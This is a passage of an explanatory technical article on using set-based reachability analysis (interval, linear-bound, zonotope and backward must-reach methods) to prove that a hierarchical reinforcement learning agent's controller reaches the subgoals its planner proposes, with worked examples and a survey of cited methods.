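# Certifying a Learned Agent's Subgoals with Set-Based Reachability Analysis

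## Agents that plan through subgoals, and why attainability needs proof

A learned agent is a program trained to choose actions, usually by trial and error. Long tasks are hard to learn this way because rewards are rare and come late. A common solution is to split the agent into a planner, which picks an intermediate state to aim for (the subgoal), and a controller, which picks the step-by-step actions that should lead there. When these parts learn from reward, researchers call the approach hierarchical reinforcement learning.

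The split helps only if the controller can reach the subgoals the planner proposes, and most researchers judge this from sample runs. Set-based reachability analysis, a technique from control engineering and software verification, offers a stricter check. It takes a whole set of starting states and computes a set that encloses every state the system could be in later. If that enclosure lies inside the subgoal, the agent will reach the subgoal from every one of those starting states, at least in the analyst's model.

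### The planner and the controller

A four-legged robot that has to cross a maze room by room can be run by a planner and a controller. The planner picks a spot just past the first doorway, the controller drives the leg joints for, say, fifty steps, and the planner then picks the next spot, wherever the robot has ended up. *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes this setup as two policies that act at different intervals. Every *k* steps the planner reads the state and issues a subgoal, and at each step in between, the controller reads the state and the subgoal and issues an action. In the basic scheme, the planner's reward is the task reward summed over those *k* steps, while the controller's reward at each step is minus the remaining distance to the subgoal. The controller therefore gets no reward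 for leaving the maze, and the planner gets no reward for picking subgoals the robot can reach.

The state is the list of numbers, such as position, heading, joint angles and speeds, that determines what can happen next. A policy is a rule that turns a state, here together with a subgoal, into an action, and the environment turns a state and an action into the next state. When the subgoal is fixed, the policy and environment together form a single map from one state to the next, s′ = F(s), called the closed loop. With chance or disturbances, F(s) is a set of possible next states. If R₀ is a set of starting states, then R₁ is the set of all states F can produce from members of R₀, R₂ is the set of all states F can produce from members of R₁, and so on. Rₜ is called the reachable set at step *t*.

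A subgoal can be specified as a point or a set. Planners often output a point in a small goal space, such as a position on the floor plan, and a fixed function reduces the full state to those coordinates. No robot lands exactly on a point, so the subgoal comes with a tolerance. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2025) counts a subgoal as reached when the remaining distance falls below a threshold λ. A point subgoal therefore represents the set of all full states whose position is less than λ from the point, in any posture and at any speed. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain et al., 2024) defines a target directly as a set of states, with a function that returns 1 inside the set and 0 outside.

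Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2024), in *Subgoal Reachability in Goal Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the set's radius is small, subgoals are impossible to hit early in training, and if it is large, the controller learns to be imprecise. They therefore set the radius to a chosen quantile of the controller's miss distances over the last 1,000 subgoals. This is sensible for learning but would be useless for a proof, because the same run could count as a hit early in training and as a miss later. A proof needs a set whose size and location are both fixed. In *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020) have the planner output a displacement, so the same output ("two metres ahead") means a different destination from each starting state.

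### Why planners propose subgoals out of reach

The planner and the controller usually learn at the same time. As Srivastava and Jerath (2026) describe in *S3*, the controller has to learn to reach subgoals whose distribution keeps shifting, while the planner has to learn which subgoals to set for a controller whose skill keeps changing. For example, a robot may now easily get through a doorway it couldn't pass last week, but the planner's stored experience still records the failure.

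The standard fix is to rewrite the old records. HIRO, a widely used method from 2018, replaces the subgoal in each record with one that better explains the recorded actions under the current controller. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, observe that the planner then learns directly about the substitute but not about the subgoal it chose. They built a method that estimates the value of the chosen subgoal under the current controller, and compared it with their own implementation of HIRO on simulated tasks in which a four-legged robot must walk and move an object. After 10 million steps, over five paired training runs, their method succeeded 32.8% of the time on the task called Fall, against 9.6% for HIRO. On Push, success was 14.0% against 0.0%, with a 95% interval for the difference that includes zero. Even the new method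 failed most of the time on both tasks, but these figures measure task completion, so they are only indirect evidence about whether subgoals are attainable.

Training the planner and controller separately is the straightforward approach to shifting targets, according to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, but it does not remove the mismatch between them. In *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from demonstrations, the same failure of coordination persists when the two learn independently from fixed data. Freezing the controller still has a clear advantage, because a proof about a closed loop holds only for a particular set of network weights, and any further training voids it.

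A subtler cause is how agents learn from failure. Hindsight relabelling takes a run that missed its subgoal and treats the place where the robot ended up as if it had been the subgoal. This gives the controller useful practice, but Hwang and colleagues argue that applying it to the planner hides the fact that the subgoal was a bad choice, so the planner keeps choosing it. Their method records the failure, gives it zero return and ends the episode there. On nine simulated tasks with five training runs each, it beat seven earlier methods. The more telling result comes from an ablation on a maze where the robot must collect two keys before the exit. The agent did not learn the task at all when the failure records were removed, or when hindsight relabelling was restored for the planner. This result comes from one environment, but the effect there is large.

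Planners also get the physics wrong. Two spots on either side of a wall are close on the floor plan but far apart for the robot, so Zhang and colleagues reject straight-line distance as a guide. Hwang and colleagues found that even with a correct map, their robot often failed when it followed the shortest path down a narrow corridor beside a wall, because the path cost did not account for collisions. Language models used as planners may also propose subgoals that are plausible but physically infeasible, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

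Zhao and colleagues measured how often a learned planner proposes impossible subgoals, using a grid world small enough to compute exact answers. The agent crosses a 12-by-12 field of lava to collect a sword and a shield, neither of which it can put down again. Around 3% of the targets that the agent's generator proposed corresponded to no state of the game. Around 5% were real states that the agent could no longer reach, such as one without the sword after it had picked the sword up. If these errors were independent, about a third of plans with five subgoals would contain at least one (1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.34).

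### What learned scores and test runs establish

Several groups have given the planner a learned measure of whether a subgoal is within reach. Zhang and colleagues define the distance between two states as the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one to the other, and they limit the planner to subgoals at most *k* steps away. They prove that the planner can still act optimally under this restriction if the environment is deterministic, every state can be reached from every other, and the controller is optimal. The last condition is the weak one, because a subgoal can be *k* steps away for an optimal controller but out of reach for the agent's actual controller.

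In practice nobody can compute that distance exactly, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it. They log which pairs of visited states lay within *k* steps of each other on past runs, combining runs by controllers from different stages of training. They then train a network to place such pairs close together. The network extrapolates to unvisited states. Its distance is also symmetric by construction, so it is the same in both directions even when a robot can drop off a ledge but cannot climb back up.

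Luo and colleagues instead score the planner and controller as a pair. Their measure is the expected ratio of the distance to the subgoal after the *k* steps to the distance at the start, so lower is better. In their example, a run that starts 10 units away and ends 3 away scores 0.3, which is better than the 0.4 for a run that starts 5 away and ends 2 away. But with a tolerance of 2.5 units, only the second run attains its subgoal. The score measures progress, which is useful for training. With it, success in a maze task stayed around 0.9 whether the planner set a subgoal every 5, 10, 20 or 50 steps, and the method also beat HIRO on a simulated humanoid with a 274-dimensional state. Every agent started from the same position to make the comparison fair, so these results describe typical behaviour from only that position.

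Srivastava and Jerath train a network to predict the distribution of places where the controller will end up, and reward the planner for choosing subgoals for which that distribution has little spread. Such a planner should favour a hallway junction over a narrow doorway when both are within reach, because the outcome at the junction is more certain. But low spread doesn't guarantee that the controller reaches the subgoal, since a controller that always stops one metre short is perfectly predictable.

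The evaluator that Zhao and colleagues built comes closest to testing whether an agent can reach its targets. For a given state, policy and target, it estimates the probability of arrival at each time step, and the agent discards targets that appear infeasible. It markedly reduced errors in their grid worlds over 20 independent runs. They acknowledge that the evaluator's estimates can also be wrong, especially when it is trained only on targets the agent has reached before, so they add generated and long-past targets to its training data. Their definition of feasibility is also weak, since it requires only a probability of arrival above zero, which a robot that gets through the doorway once in a thousand attempts would satisfy.

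A planner that learns from recorded failures can still fail to penalize an unreliable region. Hwang and colleagues multiply the cost of entering a region by one or by five times its failure rate, whichever is larger (five was their best setting). A region where one attempt in five fails therefore gets no added penalty.

The textbook advises measuring the controller's success on its own before blaming the planner. A single failed test run shows that the controller does not attain the subgoal from every starting point. If 300 runs from random starting points in a room all succeed, the failure rate is probably below 1%, since at a rate of 1% all 300 would succeed with a probability of only about 0.05 (0.99³⁰⁰). But that rate is an average over the room, under the distribution from which the tester drew the starts. If the failing starts form a thin strip that covers a thousandth of the floor,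 300 random runs will miss it about three times in four. More runs make it likelier that a thin strip will be found, but no finite number can test every point in a continuous set. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, make the same distinction between falsification, which searches for a counterexample and guarantees nothing when it finds none, and verification, which aims to prove that no counterexample exists.

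### Enclosing every run at once

Tracking a set of states can prove that a robot reaches a subgoal from every start in a range, which test runs alone cannot do. For example, a robot moves along a corridor, and its state s is its position in metres. The subgoal is any position between 3.4 and 4.6. At each step, the controller halves the robot's distance to the 4-metre mark, so s′ = 0.5s + 2. If the robot starts anywhere between 0 and 1, it is between 2 and 2.5 after one step, between 3 and 3.25 after two, and between 3.5 and 3.625 after three. That last interval lies inside the subgoal, so every start succeeds. Tracking the two endpoints is enough here because the update rule preserves the order of positions. This shortcut is not available for a neural network controlling a robot in a maze, where the exact reachable set is usually too complicated to compute.

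Reachability analysis therefore computes a simpler set, called an over-approximation, that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. In the corridor, the subgoal runs from 3.4 to 4.6, and the true reachable set runs from 3.5 to 3.625. The interval from 3.45 to 3.7 is an over-approximation that fits inside the subgoal, which proves that the robot always arrives. The interval from 3.3 to 3.8 is also a correct over-approximation, but it extends past the left edge of the subgoal, so the check fails even though the robot would arrive every time. The amount by which an over-approximation exceeds the true reachable set is called its conservatism, and it can leave true properties unproved.

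A short bar from 3.52 to 3.6, wholly within the shading, is an under-approximation, so every point on it is the endpoint of some run. It can show that some runs miss the subgoal, but not that all runs reach it. If the subgoal began at 3.6, almost the whole bar would lie outside it, and the robot would miss from at least some starts.

A method is sound if its positive answers are always true of the model it analyses. Checking an over-approximation against the subgoal is sound in this sense. A "not proved" answer is inconclusive, because the robot may fail to reach the subgoal or the over-approximation may be too loose. Soundness also covers only the model, so the proof does not apply to the real robot if the floor is more slippery than the equations allow.

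Some algorithms, including GARA and STAR, use reachability analysis to learn the subgoals themselves. "Attained" can mean that every run reaches the subgoal or only that at least one does. The value of a reachability result always depends on what went into the computation, so the question is under what assumptions a computed set can prove that a subgoal will be attained.

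## What has to be shown for a single subgoal

"Attainable" can mean that the trained controller always reaches the subgoal, that it sometimes does, or that some controller could. These claims differ when something outside the agent's control affects the motion, such as a slippery floor or a gust of wind. Control engineers call this a disturbance, and usually assume only that its size stays within known bounds.

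Let G be the subgoal, T the time limit, and Fᵗ(s) the set of all states the closed loop can be in exactly *t* steps after starting in state s, whatever the disturbances do. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", the claims about a start s are:

- **The controller always arrives:** ∃ t ≤ T such that Fᵗ(s) ⊆ G. At some step, every possible state lies inside the subgoal.
- **The controller sometimes arrives:** ∃ t ≤ T such that Fᵗ(s) ∩ G ≠ ∅. At some step, at least one possible state lies inside the subgoal.
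- **Some controller could arrive:** ∃ u ∀ w ∃ t ≤ T such that φ(t; s, u, w) ∈ G. Here φ is the state at time *t* under the control inputs u and the disturbances w, so some choice of inputs works against every disturbance.

Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot (2026), in *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control*, use the formula for "some controller". The learned scores described earlier address the weaker claims. Zhao and colleagues' evaluator roughly tests for "sometimes", and Zhang and colleagues' distance concerns what some controller could do. A certificate for the trained agent has to show that its own controller always reaches the subgoal.

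### Inside, overlapping or outside

Suppose a robot's state x is its position relative to a mark on the floor. At each step the controller halves x, and a disturbance then shifts the robot by up to 0.1 in either direction, so x′ = 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1. The robot can start anywhere in [1, 2], and the subgoal is [−0.5, 0.5]. After one step its lowest possible position is 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 and its highest is 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 = 1.1. The same calculation gives [0.1, 0.65] after two steps and [−0.05, 0.425] after three. The last interval lies inside the subgoal, so the robot is in the subgoal at step 3 from every possible start and under every allowed disturbance.

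These intervals are exact, but reachability is undecidable for most nonlinear systems, as *ReachNN* (2019) points out, so no algorithm can answer every reachability question about them correctly. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) therefore computes an over-approximation of the reachable set and checks whether it lies inside the subgoal. This check is sufficient because the over-approximation contains every reachable state.

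Conservatism builds up from step to step and can delay a proof. Suppose a method adds 0.05 of error to each end of the interval at every step. The computed set at step 3 is [−0.1375, 0.5125], which extends 0.0125 beyond the subgoal. The proof succeeds only at step 4, when the set is about [−0.22, 0.41], which is too late if the time limit is three steps.

Overlap between the reachable set and the subgoal doesn't show that every run ends in the subgoal. At step 2 the exact set [0.1, 0.65] overlaps the subgoal, but a robot that started at 2 and was unlucky twice is at 0.65, outside it. Overlap with an over-approximation doesn't even show that the controller sometimes reaches the subgoal, because the overlapping part may consist entirely of states that no run reaches. A single simulated run that ends in the subgoal does show that the controller can reach it, at least from that run's starting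 point.

No run can reach a state outside an over-approximation. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) uses this fact to rule out unwanted states, and the same reasoning can rule out a subgoal. If the computed set misses the subgoal at every step up to the time limit, the controller fails from every start. For example, if the subgoal were [−0.5, −0.25], this controller would never reach it, however long it ran, though another controller might. The lower ends of the sets are 1, 0.4, 0.1, −0.05 and so on, falling towards −0.2 but never passing it.

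### One arrival time or many

Hu and colleagues check the subgoal at one final step, so the robot has to be inside it at that step from every start. The check is simple because it compares only one pair of sets, but it is stricter than checking that the robot reaches the subgoal at some point from every start. For example, suppose a cart moves forward exactly 1 metre per step, starts anywhere between 0 and 2 metres, and has a subgoal between 3 and 4.2 metres. The cart reaches the subgoal from every start because its steps are shorter than the subgoal's 1.2-metre width. But its possible positions always span 2 metres, so they never all fit inside the subgoal at once.

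The difference is in the order of the quantifiers. With S as the set of starts, a common arrival time means

∃ t ≤ T ∀ s ∈ S: Fᵗ(s) ⊆ G,

while a separate arrival time for each start means

∀ s ∈ S ∃ t ≤ T: Fᵗ(s) ⊆ G.

Any system that satisfies the common-time formula also satisfies the separate-time formula, but the converse fails for the cart. Even the separate-time formula can be too strict when there are disturbances. Suppose the cart starts at exactly 0 and its wheels slip, so that each step covers between 0.8 and 1.2 metres. Its position is in [2.4, 3.6] at step 3 and in [3.2, 4.8] at step 4, and neither interval fits inside the subgoal. But every run reaches the subgoal, at step 3 or step 4 depending on the slip. To capture this, the formula has to let the arrival time depend on the disturbance as well, as in ∀ s ∀ w ∃ t.

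An analyst can prove these weaker forms by cutting the reachable set into pieces. The algorithm in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) stops following a piece once it lies wholly inside the target and continues with the others. For the slipping cart, cutting [2.4, 3.6] at 3 gives an upper piece, [3, 3.6], that is already inside the subgoal. The lower piece, [2.4, 3], moves to [3.2, 4.2] at the next step and is then just inside the subgoal too. However, cutting creates more sets to follow.

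Which form is needed depends on the planner. If it issues a new subgoal every *k* steps regardless of progress, the robot must be inside the current subgoal at step *k*, so a common time is required. If it issues a new subgoal only after the robot arrives, separate times are enough. The choice hardly matters for the robot that halves its distance, because once it is inside [−0.5, 0.5], the next step keeps it within [−0.35, 0.35].

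### Working backwards from the subgoal

Forward analysis fixes the starts and computes where they lead. Backward analysis fixes the subgoal and computes which starts lead there, so one calculation covers every start the planner might care about. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, distinguish two such sets:

must-reach set = {s : Fᵗ(s) ⊆ G}

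may-reach set = {s : Fᵗ(s) ∩ G ≠ ∅}

Every run from a state in the must-reach set is in the target after *t* steps. A state in the may-reach set has at least one such run.

For the halving robot, the position after two steps is 0.25x + 0.5w₁ + w₂, and the disturbances contribute at most 0.15 in either direction. The robot is certain to be in the subgoal if 0.25|x| + 0.15 ≤ 0.5, so the two-step must-reach set is [−1.4, 1.4]. It could be there if 0.25|x| − 0.15 ≤ 0.5, so the two-step may-reach set is [−2.6, 2.6]. If the robot starts at 2, the disturbances determine whether it is in the subgoal at step 2. The three-step must-reach set is [−2.6, 2.6], which contains every start in [1, 2], in agreement with the forward calculation. With no disturbances, the must-reach and may-reach sets would be identical.

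Exact backward sets are usually as hard to compute as exact forward ones, and the safe direction of error depends on the type of set. To certify arrival, the computed must-reach set has to be an under-approximation. If a method returned the too-large set [−1.6, 1.6] for two steps, it would certify a start at 1.5, from which the robot can end up at 0.525, outside the subgoal. May-reach sets are mainly useful for states the robot must avoid, since a start outside the may-reach set of a forbidden region can't lead into it at that step. These sets should be over-approximated, because leaving out a dangerous start would produce a false guarantee.

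Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) note in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* that for many traditional systems, going backwards is no harder than going forwards because the two differ only by a change of variables, but that this is not true for neural networks. The ReLU, a common building block of networks, replaces every negative number with zero, so an output of zero could have come from any negative input. The weight matrices between layers are also often not invertible. In the closed loop, the analyst can't undo a step without knowing which action the controller took, and that action depends on the earlier state the analyst is trying to find.

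Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, get around this without inverting the network. They first find all the states from which at least one permitted action leads to the target, whether or not the network would choose it. They then bound the network's outputs over that region, using methods designed for running networks forwards, and keep only the states from which some action within those bounds leads to the target. The result is an over-approximation, so it is better suited to showing that the agent avoids the target than that it reaches it.

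Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute exact backward sets for systems in which ReLU networks represent both the controller and the environment. They describe each set with continuous variables and with binary variables that record which ReLUs are active. The number of binary variables grows with the size of the network and the number of steps, so they also give a version that caps this number and over-approximates the set.

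### Meeting in the middle with FaBRIC

FaBRIC, a method that Akinwande and colleagues published in March 2026, combines forward analysis from the starting states with backward analysis from the target. If the forward over-approximation after F steps lies inside an under-approximation of the B-step must-reach set, the system reaches the target at step F + B. In the halving example, one forward step gives [0.4, 1.1], which lies inside the two-step must-reach set [−1.4, 1.4], so the robot arrives at step 3.

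The method for over-approximating a may-reach set starts from the whole region in which the system operates. It replaces the equations of motion and the network with bounds that an optimiser can handle. The optimiser then finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which the target can still be reached, which gives a box. The bounds are tighter over this smaller box, so the method repeats the calculation until the box nearly stops shrinking.

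To find a must-reach set, the method chooses a candidate box, runs forward analysis from it, and accepts the box only if the result lies inside the target. Every certified backward set therefore has a forward proof. One way to choose the box is to shrink the may-reach box towards its centre. Another, called CRISP, samples many starting states, keeps those that succeed, and fits the largest box it can inside their convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains them). A variant called CLEAN looks for the largest box that contains no failing sample. The forward check is essential because samples alone can miss a failure.

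Tests of these methods used a cart with an actuator (TORA), a simple car (Unicycle) and a rotating aircraft (Attitude), each with three sizes of neural controller. The methods' may-reach boxes were over 40 times smaller than an earlier method's on the car and over 2,900 times smaller on the aircraft, partly because the earlier method ran out of time and returned looser bounds.

The must-reach results are more modest. For the aircraft, CRISP took about 90 minutes to go back five steps and found a box with a volume of about 0.0007. A six-dimensional cube with that volume has sides of 0.3, whereas the goal box has sides of 1. Nobody knows the size of the true must-reach set, so it isn't clear how much of it the box misses. But an earlier method found no usable set for the car or the aircraft.

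The times below are for the medium-sized controllers. A single forward run checks both arrival and avoidance, while FaBRIC needs a separate run for each.

| System | State variables | Steps forward + backward | Forward only | FaBRIC, arrival | FaBRIC, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
| Attitude | 6 | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s |

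For the car, FaBRIC proved arrival 4 to 8 times faster than forward analysis, depending on the controller, and 2 to 4 times faster when both of its runs are counted. Only 3 of the 50 steps ran backwards, which suggests that the last few steps were by far the slowest part of the forward analysis. For the aircraft, FaBRIC was slower than forward analysis at proving arrival and took about twice as long to prove both properties. The split between forward and backward steps was chosen by hand, and automating it is left to future work.

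The proofs also cover a very narrow range of conditions. The car's starting set is only 0.05 wide in each direction on the floor and 0.01 wide in heading and speed. The only disturbance in the three systems is a change of at most 0.0001 in one of the car's equations, so the proofs hardly test the difference between "must" and "may". Proving arrival for the aircraft took about two hours for one second of simulated flight.

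### Whether any controller could arrive

When a proof fails, it's useful to know whether the controller needs more training or whether no controller could reach the subgoal. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability addresses this by treating the problem as a game between two players, one choosing control inputs to reach the subgoal and the other choosing disturbances to prevent it.

The method begins with a function ℓ(x) that is zero or negative inside the subgoal and positive outside. In the example, ℓ(x) = |x| − 0.5 works. It then computes a value function V for longer and longer time limits, starting with V₀ = ℓ:

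Vₖ₊₁(x) = min { ℓ(x), minᵤ max_w Vₖ(f(x, u, w)) }

Here f gives the next state, the controller picks u to make the value small, and the disturbance picks w to make it large. Some controller can guarantee arrival within *k* steps exactly when Vₖ(x) ≤ 0. In continuous time the recursion becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs differential equation, and the states with V ≤ 0 are again those from which some controller can guarantee arrival.

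Suppose the halving robot could also add a push u of up to 0.3 in either direction, so that x′ = 0.5x + u + w. Some controller can then guarantee arrival within one step from any state in [−1.4, 1.4], and within two steps from any state in [−3.2, 3.2]. The original controller, which never pushes, guarantees arrival within two steps only from [−1.4, 1.4]. If the robot starts at 3, the subgoal is therefore reasonable and the problem is the controller, but no controller, however it is trained, can guarantee arrival in two steps from 4.

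In the formula, the controller chooses u without knowing the current disturbance w, which may depend on u. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) makes the same cautious assumption. The controller can still react at the next step, and this can determine whether it is guaranteed to reach the subgoal. With a narrow subgoal of [−0.12, 0.12], no fixed plan of two pushes can guarantee arrival, because the disturbances can shift the final position by 0.15 either way. A controller that measures its position after the first step can correct for the first disturbance, leaving an error of at most 0.1.

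The usual way to compute V is on a grid that covers the state space, but the computation needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. Akinwande and colleagues contrast this with methods that follow sets of trajectories forwards in time, which handle more state variables but aren't naturally suited to working backwards.

Goubault and Putot (2023), in *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, instead work directly with formulas built from "there is" (∃) and "for every" (∀). The order of these quantifiers specifies what the controller knows. If ∃ u comes before ∀ s, a single plan has to work for all starts, whereas if it comes after, the plan can depend on the start. They treat the control inputs as constant over short intervals and don't search over all possible feedback rules, which they describe as a much harder problem. A successful check therefore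 shows that a fixed plan exists, but a failed one doesn't rule out a controller that reacts as it goes.

Their method also produces inner approximations (or under-approximations), which are much rarer than outer ones. It computes both kinds from bounds on a function's slope. Suppose a function equals 0.75 at 1.5, and its slope stays between 0.4 and 0.6 over the interval [1, 2]. Moving from 1.5 to either end of the interval changes the value by at least 0.2 and at most 0.3, so the function must take every value in [0.55, 0.95] and cannot take any value outside [0.45, 1.05]. In longer formulas, variables the controller chooses widen these sets, and variables the disturbance chooses narrow them.

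Inner approximations get harder with several state variables, because they can't be put together one coordinate at a time. Goubault and Putot tried an exact algebraic method on a small car model, and it timed out on the full problem. It solved for the two position coordinates and the heading separately, in under half a minute each. Combining these answers gives a valid outer approximation but not an inner one, because reaching a certain x and reaching a certain y might need different steering inputs, and the car can use only one at a time.

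Goubault and colleagues extended this work in 2026 to find all the suitable starts in a region. Their algorithm tests a box of starts and tries to prove that all of them satisfy the formula or that none do. If it can do neither, it cuts the box in half and tests each half, stopping when the undecided boxes are smaller than a chosen size. On the car model, they looked for starting x-coordinates between −0.1 and 0.1 from which the car can reach an x-coordinate between 0.49 and 1 within half a time unit, despite small disturbances to its speed. They certified the starts from 0.05 to 0.1.

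They also report that every start from −0.1 to 0 fails, but this is wrong near the upper end. The car's speed is 1 and the disturbance can reduce it by at most 0.01, so from 0 the car still gets to about 0.495. The certified starts pass the same check, because even from 0.05 the slowest car gets to about 0.545.

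## Computing where the closed loop can go

Two endpoints were enough to enclose every reachable state of the robot that halves its distance. When the controller is a neural network and the motion follows differential equations, a tool has to build the enclosure one control step at a time, and each step can add error.

### One control step

Most digital controllers read the state at fixed intervals, such as every 0.1 seconds, and hold the chosen action until the next reading. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the loop that most analysis tools follow:

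1. Start with a set that contains every possible current state.
2. Compute a set that contains every action the network could output for those states.
3. Use the equations of motion to enclose everywhere the system could go before the next reading.
4. Keep the part of that enclosure that belongs to the moment of the next reading, and repeat from step 1.

To prove that the robot has arrived at a given reading, the tool needs only the set for that reading. To prove that the robot avoids forbidden states, the tool has to check the enclosure for the whole interval between readings, called a flowpipe, because the robot can cut a corner between two readings and be clear of it at both. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* criticises an earlier analysis of an aircraft collision-avoidance system for examining only separate instants.

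Errors compound in this loop. A set that is too large at one reading makes the range of possible actions too wide, which further enlarges the next set.

### A box through a small network

The simplest enclosure is a box, which gives each variable its own lowest and highest value. Consider a controller with two inputs, a and b, two hidden units and one output u:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a − b)

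u = h₁ − h₂

Suppose a can be anywhere in [0, 2] and b anywhere in [0, 1]. Then a + b is in [0, 3] and a − b is in [−1, 2]. After the ReLUs, h₁ is in [0, 3] and h₂ is in [0, 2]. The lowest possible u is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂, which is 0 − 2 = −2. The highest is 3 − 0 = 3.

The true range is only [0, 2]. When a is at least b, u = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b. When a is less than b, h₂ is zero and u = a + b, which is less than 2b. An output of −2 would need both h₁ = 0, which happens only at a = b = 0, and h₂ = 2, which happens only at a = 2 and b = 0. Interval arithmetic is sound and very fast, but it combines extremes that never occur together.

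### Straight-line bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, bounds a network's output by linear functions of its inputs instead of by fixed numbers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, define a linear relaxation of a function h over a box as a pair of linear functions that enclose it:

Aₗx + bₗ ≤ h(x) ≤ Aᵤx + bᵤ for every x in the box.

Weighted sums are already linear, so they add no error, and only the ReLUs need approximating. The approximation depends on the range [l, m] of the ReLU's input z:

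- If l ≥ 0, the output is exactly z.
- If m ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If l < 0 < m, the output lies on or below the line m(z − l)/(m − l), which joins the two ends of the graph. It also lies on or above any line αz with α between 0 and 1.

In the example, a + b is never negative, so h₁ = a + b exactly. The input to h₂ ranges over [−1, 2], which gives h₂ ≤ (2/3)(a − b + 1) and, with α = 1, h₂ ≥ a − b. Because u subtracts h₂, the upper bound on u uses the lower line for h₂, and the lower bound on u uses the upper line:

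u ≤ (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b

u ≥ (a + b) − (2/3)(a − b + 1) = a/3 + 5b/3 − 2/3

To compute numerical bounds, the tool takes the worst end of each input's interval. The largest value of 2b is 2, and the smallest value of the second expression is −2/3, at a = b = 0. The output is therefore in [−0.67, 2]. This interval is 2.67 wide, compared with 5 for the box method and a true width of 2.

The choice of α affects how tight the bounds are. With α = 0, the upper bound on u would have been a + b, which can be as large as 3. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

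Some agents score each action in a short list and take the one with the highest score. The tool has to show that the same action scores highest in every state in the set, or follow every action that might. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an aircraft example with nine possible instructions to the pilot, such as "do not climb". CROWN-Reach, a tool that builds on CROWN, checks at each step that only one instruction is possible.

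### Losing the link between state and action

Even with tight bounds on the network, a tool can overestimate the reachable set if it treats the action as independent of the state. Suppose x′ = x + u, and the controller outputs u = −0.5x. The closed loop is x′ = 0.5x, so any interval of states halves in width at each step, and [−0.5, 0.5] becomes [−0.25, 0.25]. A tool that stores separate intervals for x and u would bound u by [−0.25, 0.25] and add the intervals, which gives [−0.75, 0.75].

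The computed width has grown from 1 to 1.5, and it grows by the same factor at every step. After five steps it is 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, while the true width is 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03. Judging by the computed widths, a controller that steadily approaches its goal might be moving away from it.

Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, point out that separate intervals allow both extreme actions in every state, which almost never happens. Their method substitutes the linear bounds on the network into the equations of motion before looking for the extreme next states. In the example, this gives x − 0.5x = 0.5x, with no error.

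For a real network, there is a gap between the linear bounds. If they show only that u is within 0.1 of −0.5x, each step turns a width of w into 0.5w + 0.2. Starting from 1, the width is about 0.42 after five steps and never falls below 0.4. This is still far wider than the true width, but the error levels off because each step halves the error carried over from the previous one.

Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest how much it matters in practice to keep the link between state and action. One tool they tested combined α,β-CROWN, a leading network verifier, with Flow\*, a program that encloses the solutions of differential equations, but passed only ranges of actions from one to the other. It proved none of the arrival or safety properties for 29 pairs of system and controller, and disproved two. CROWN-Reach combines the same two programs but carries the linear bounds into the equations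 of motion. In Sasaki and colleagues' tests, it proved a safety property of a rotating spacecraft in 3.2 seconds, whereas the older combination had no result on a similar problem after 583 seconds. The hardware and settings also differed, so the link between state and action may not explain the whole gain.

### Zonotopes, star sets and Taylor models

Boxes also lose precision when a system rotates. If a square with sides of length 1 turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides of √2 ≈ 1.41. If that box turns by another 45 degrees, the next box has sides of 2. After eight turns the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. It's common because the rotation doesn't have to be physical. For example, the position and speed of a weight on a spring trace a loop when plotted against each other.

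A zonotope avoids this problem. It is the set of all points

c + ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + … + εₖgₖ, with every ε between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors g are called generators. In two dimensions it is a polygon with parallel opposite sides. To rotate it, or to apply any other linear map, a tool transforms the centre and each generator, and the result is exact.

Zonotopes also preserve the link between state and action if both use the same ε. In the halving example, x = 0.5ε and u = −0.25ε, so x + u = 0.25ε, which is exact. An undecided ReLU, whose input could be positive or negative, requires an approximation. In the small network, the tool can write h₂ = (2/3)(a − b) + 1/3 + ε/3, where ε is a new variable that covers the approximation error, which puts u in [−0.67, 2.33]. Each undecided ReLU adds a generator, so tools eventually have to merge some generators, which brings back part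 of the wrapping error.

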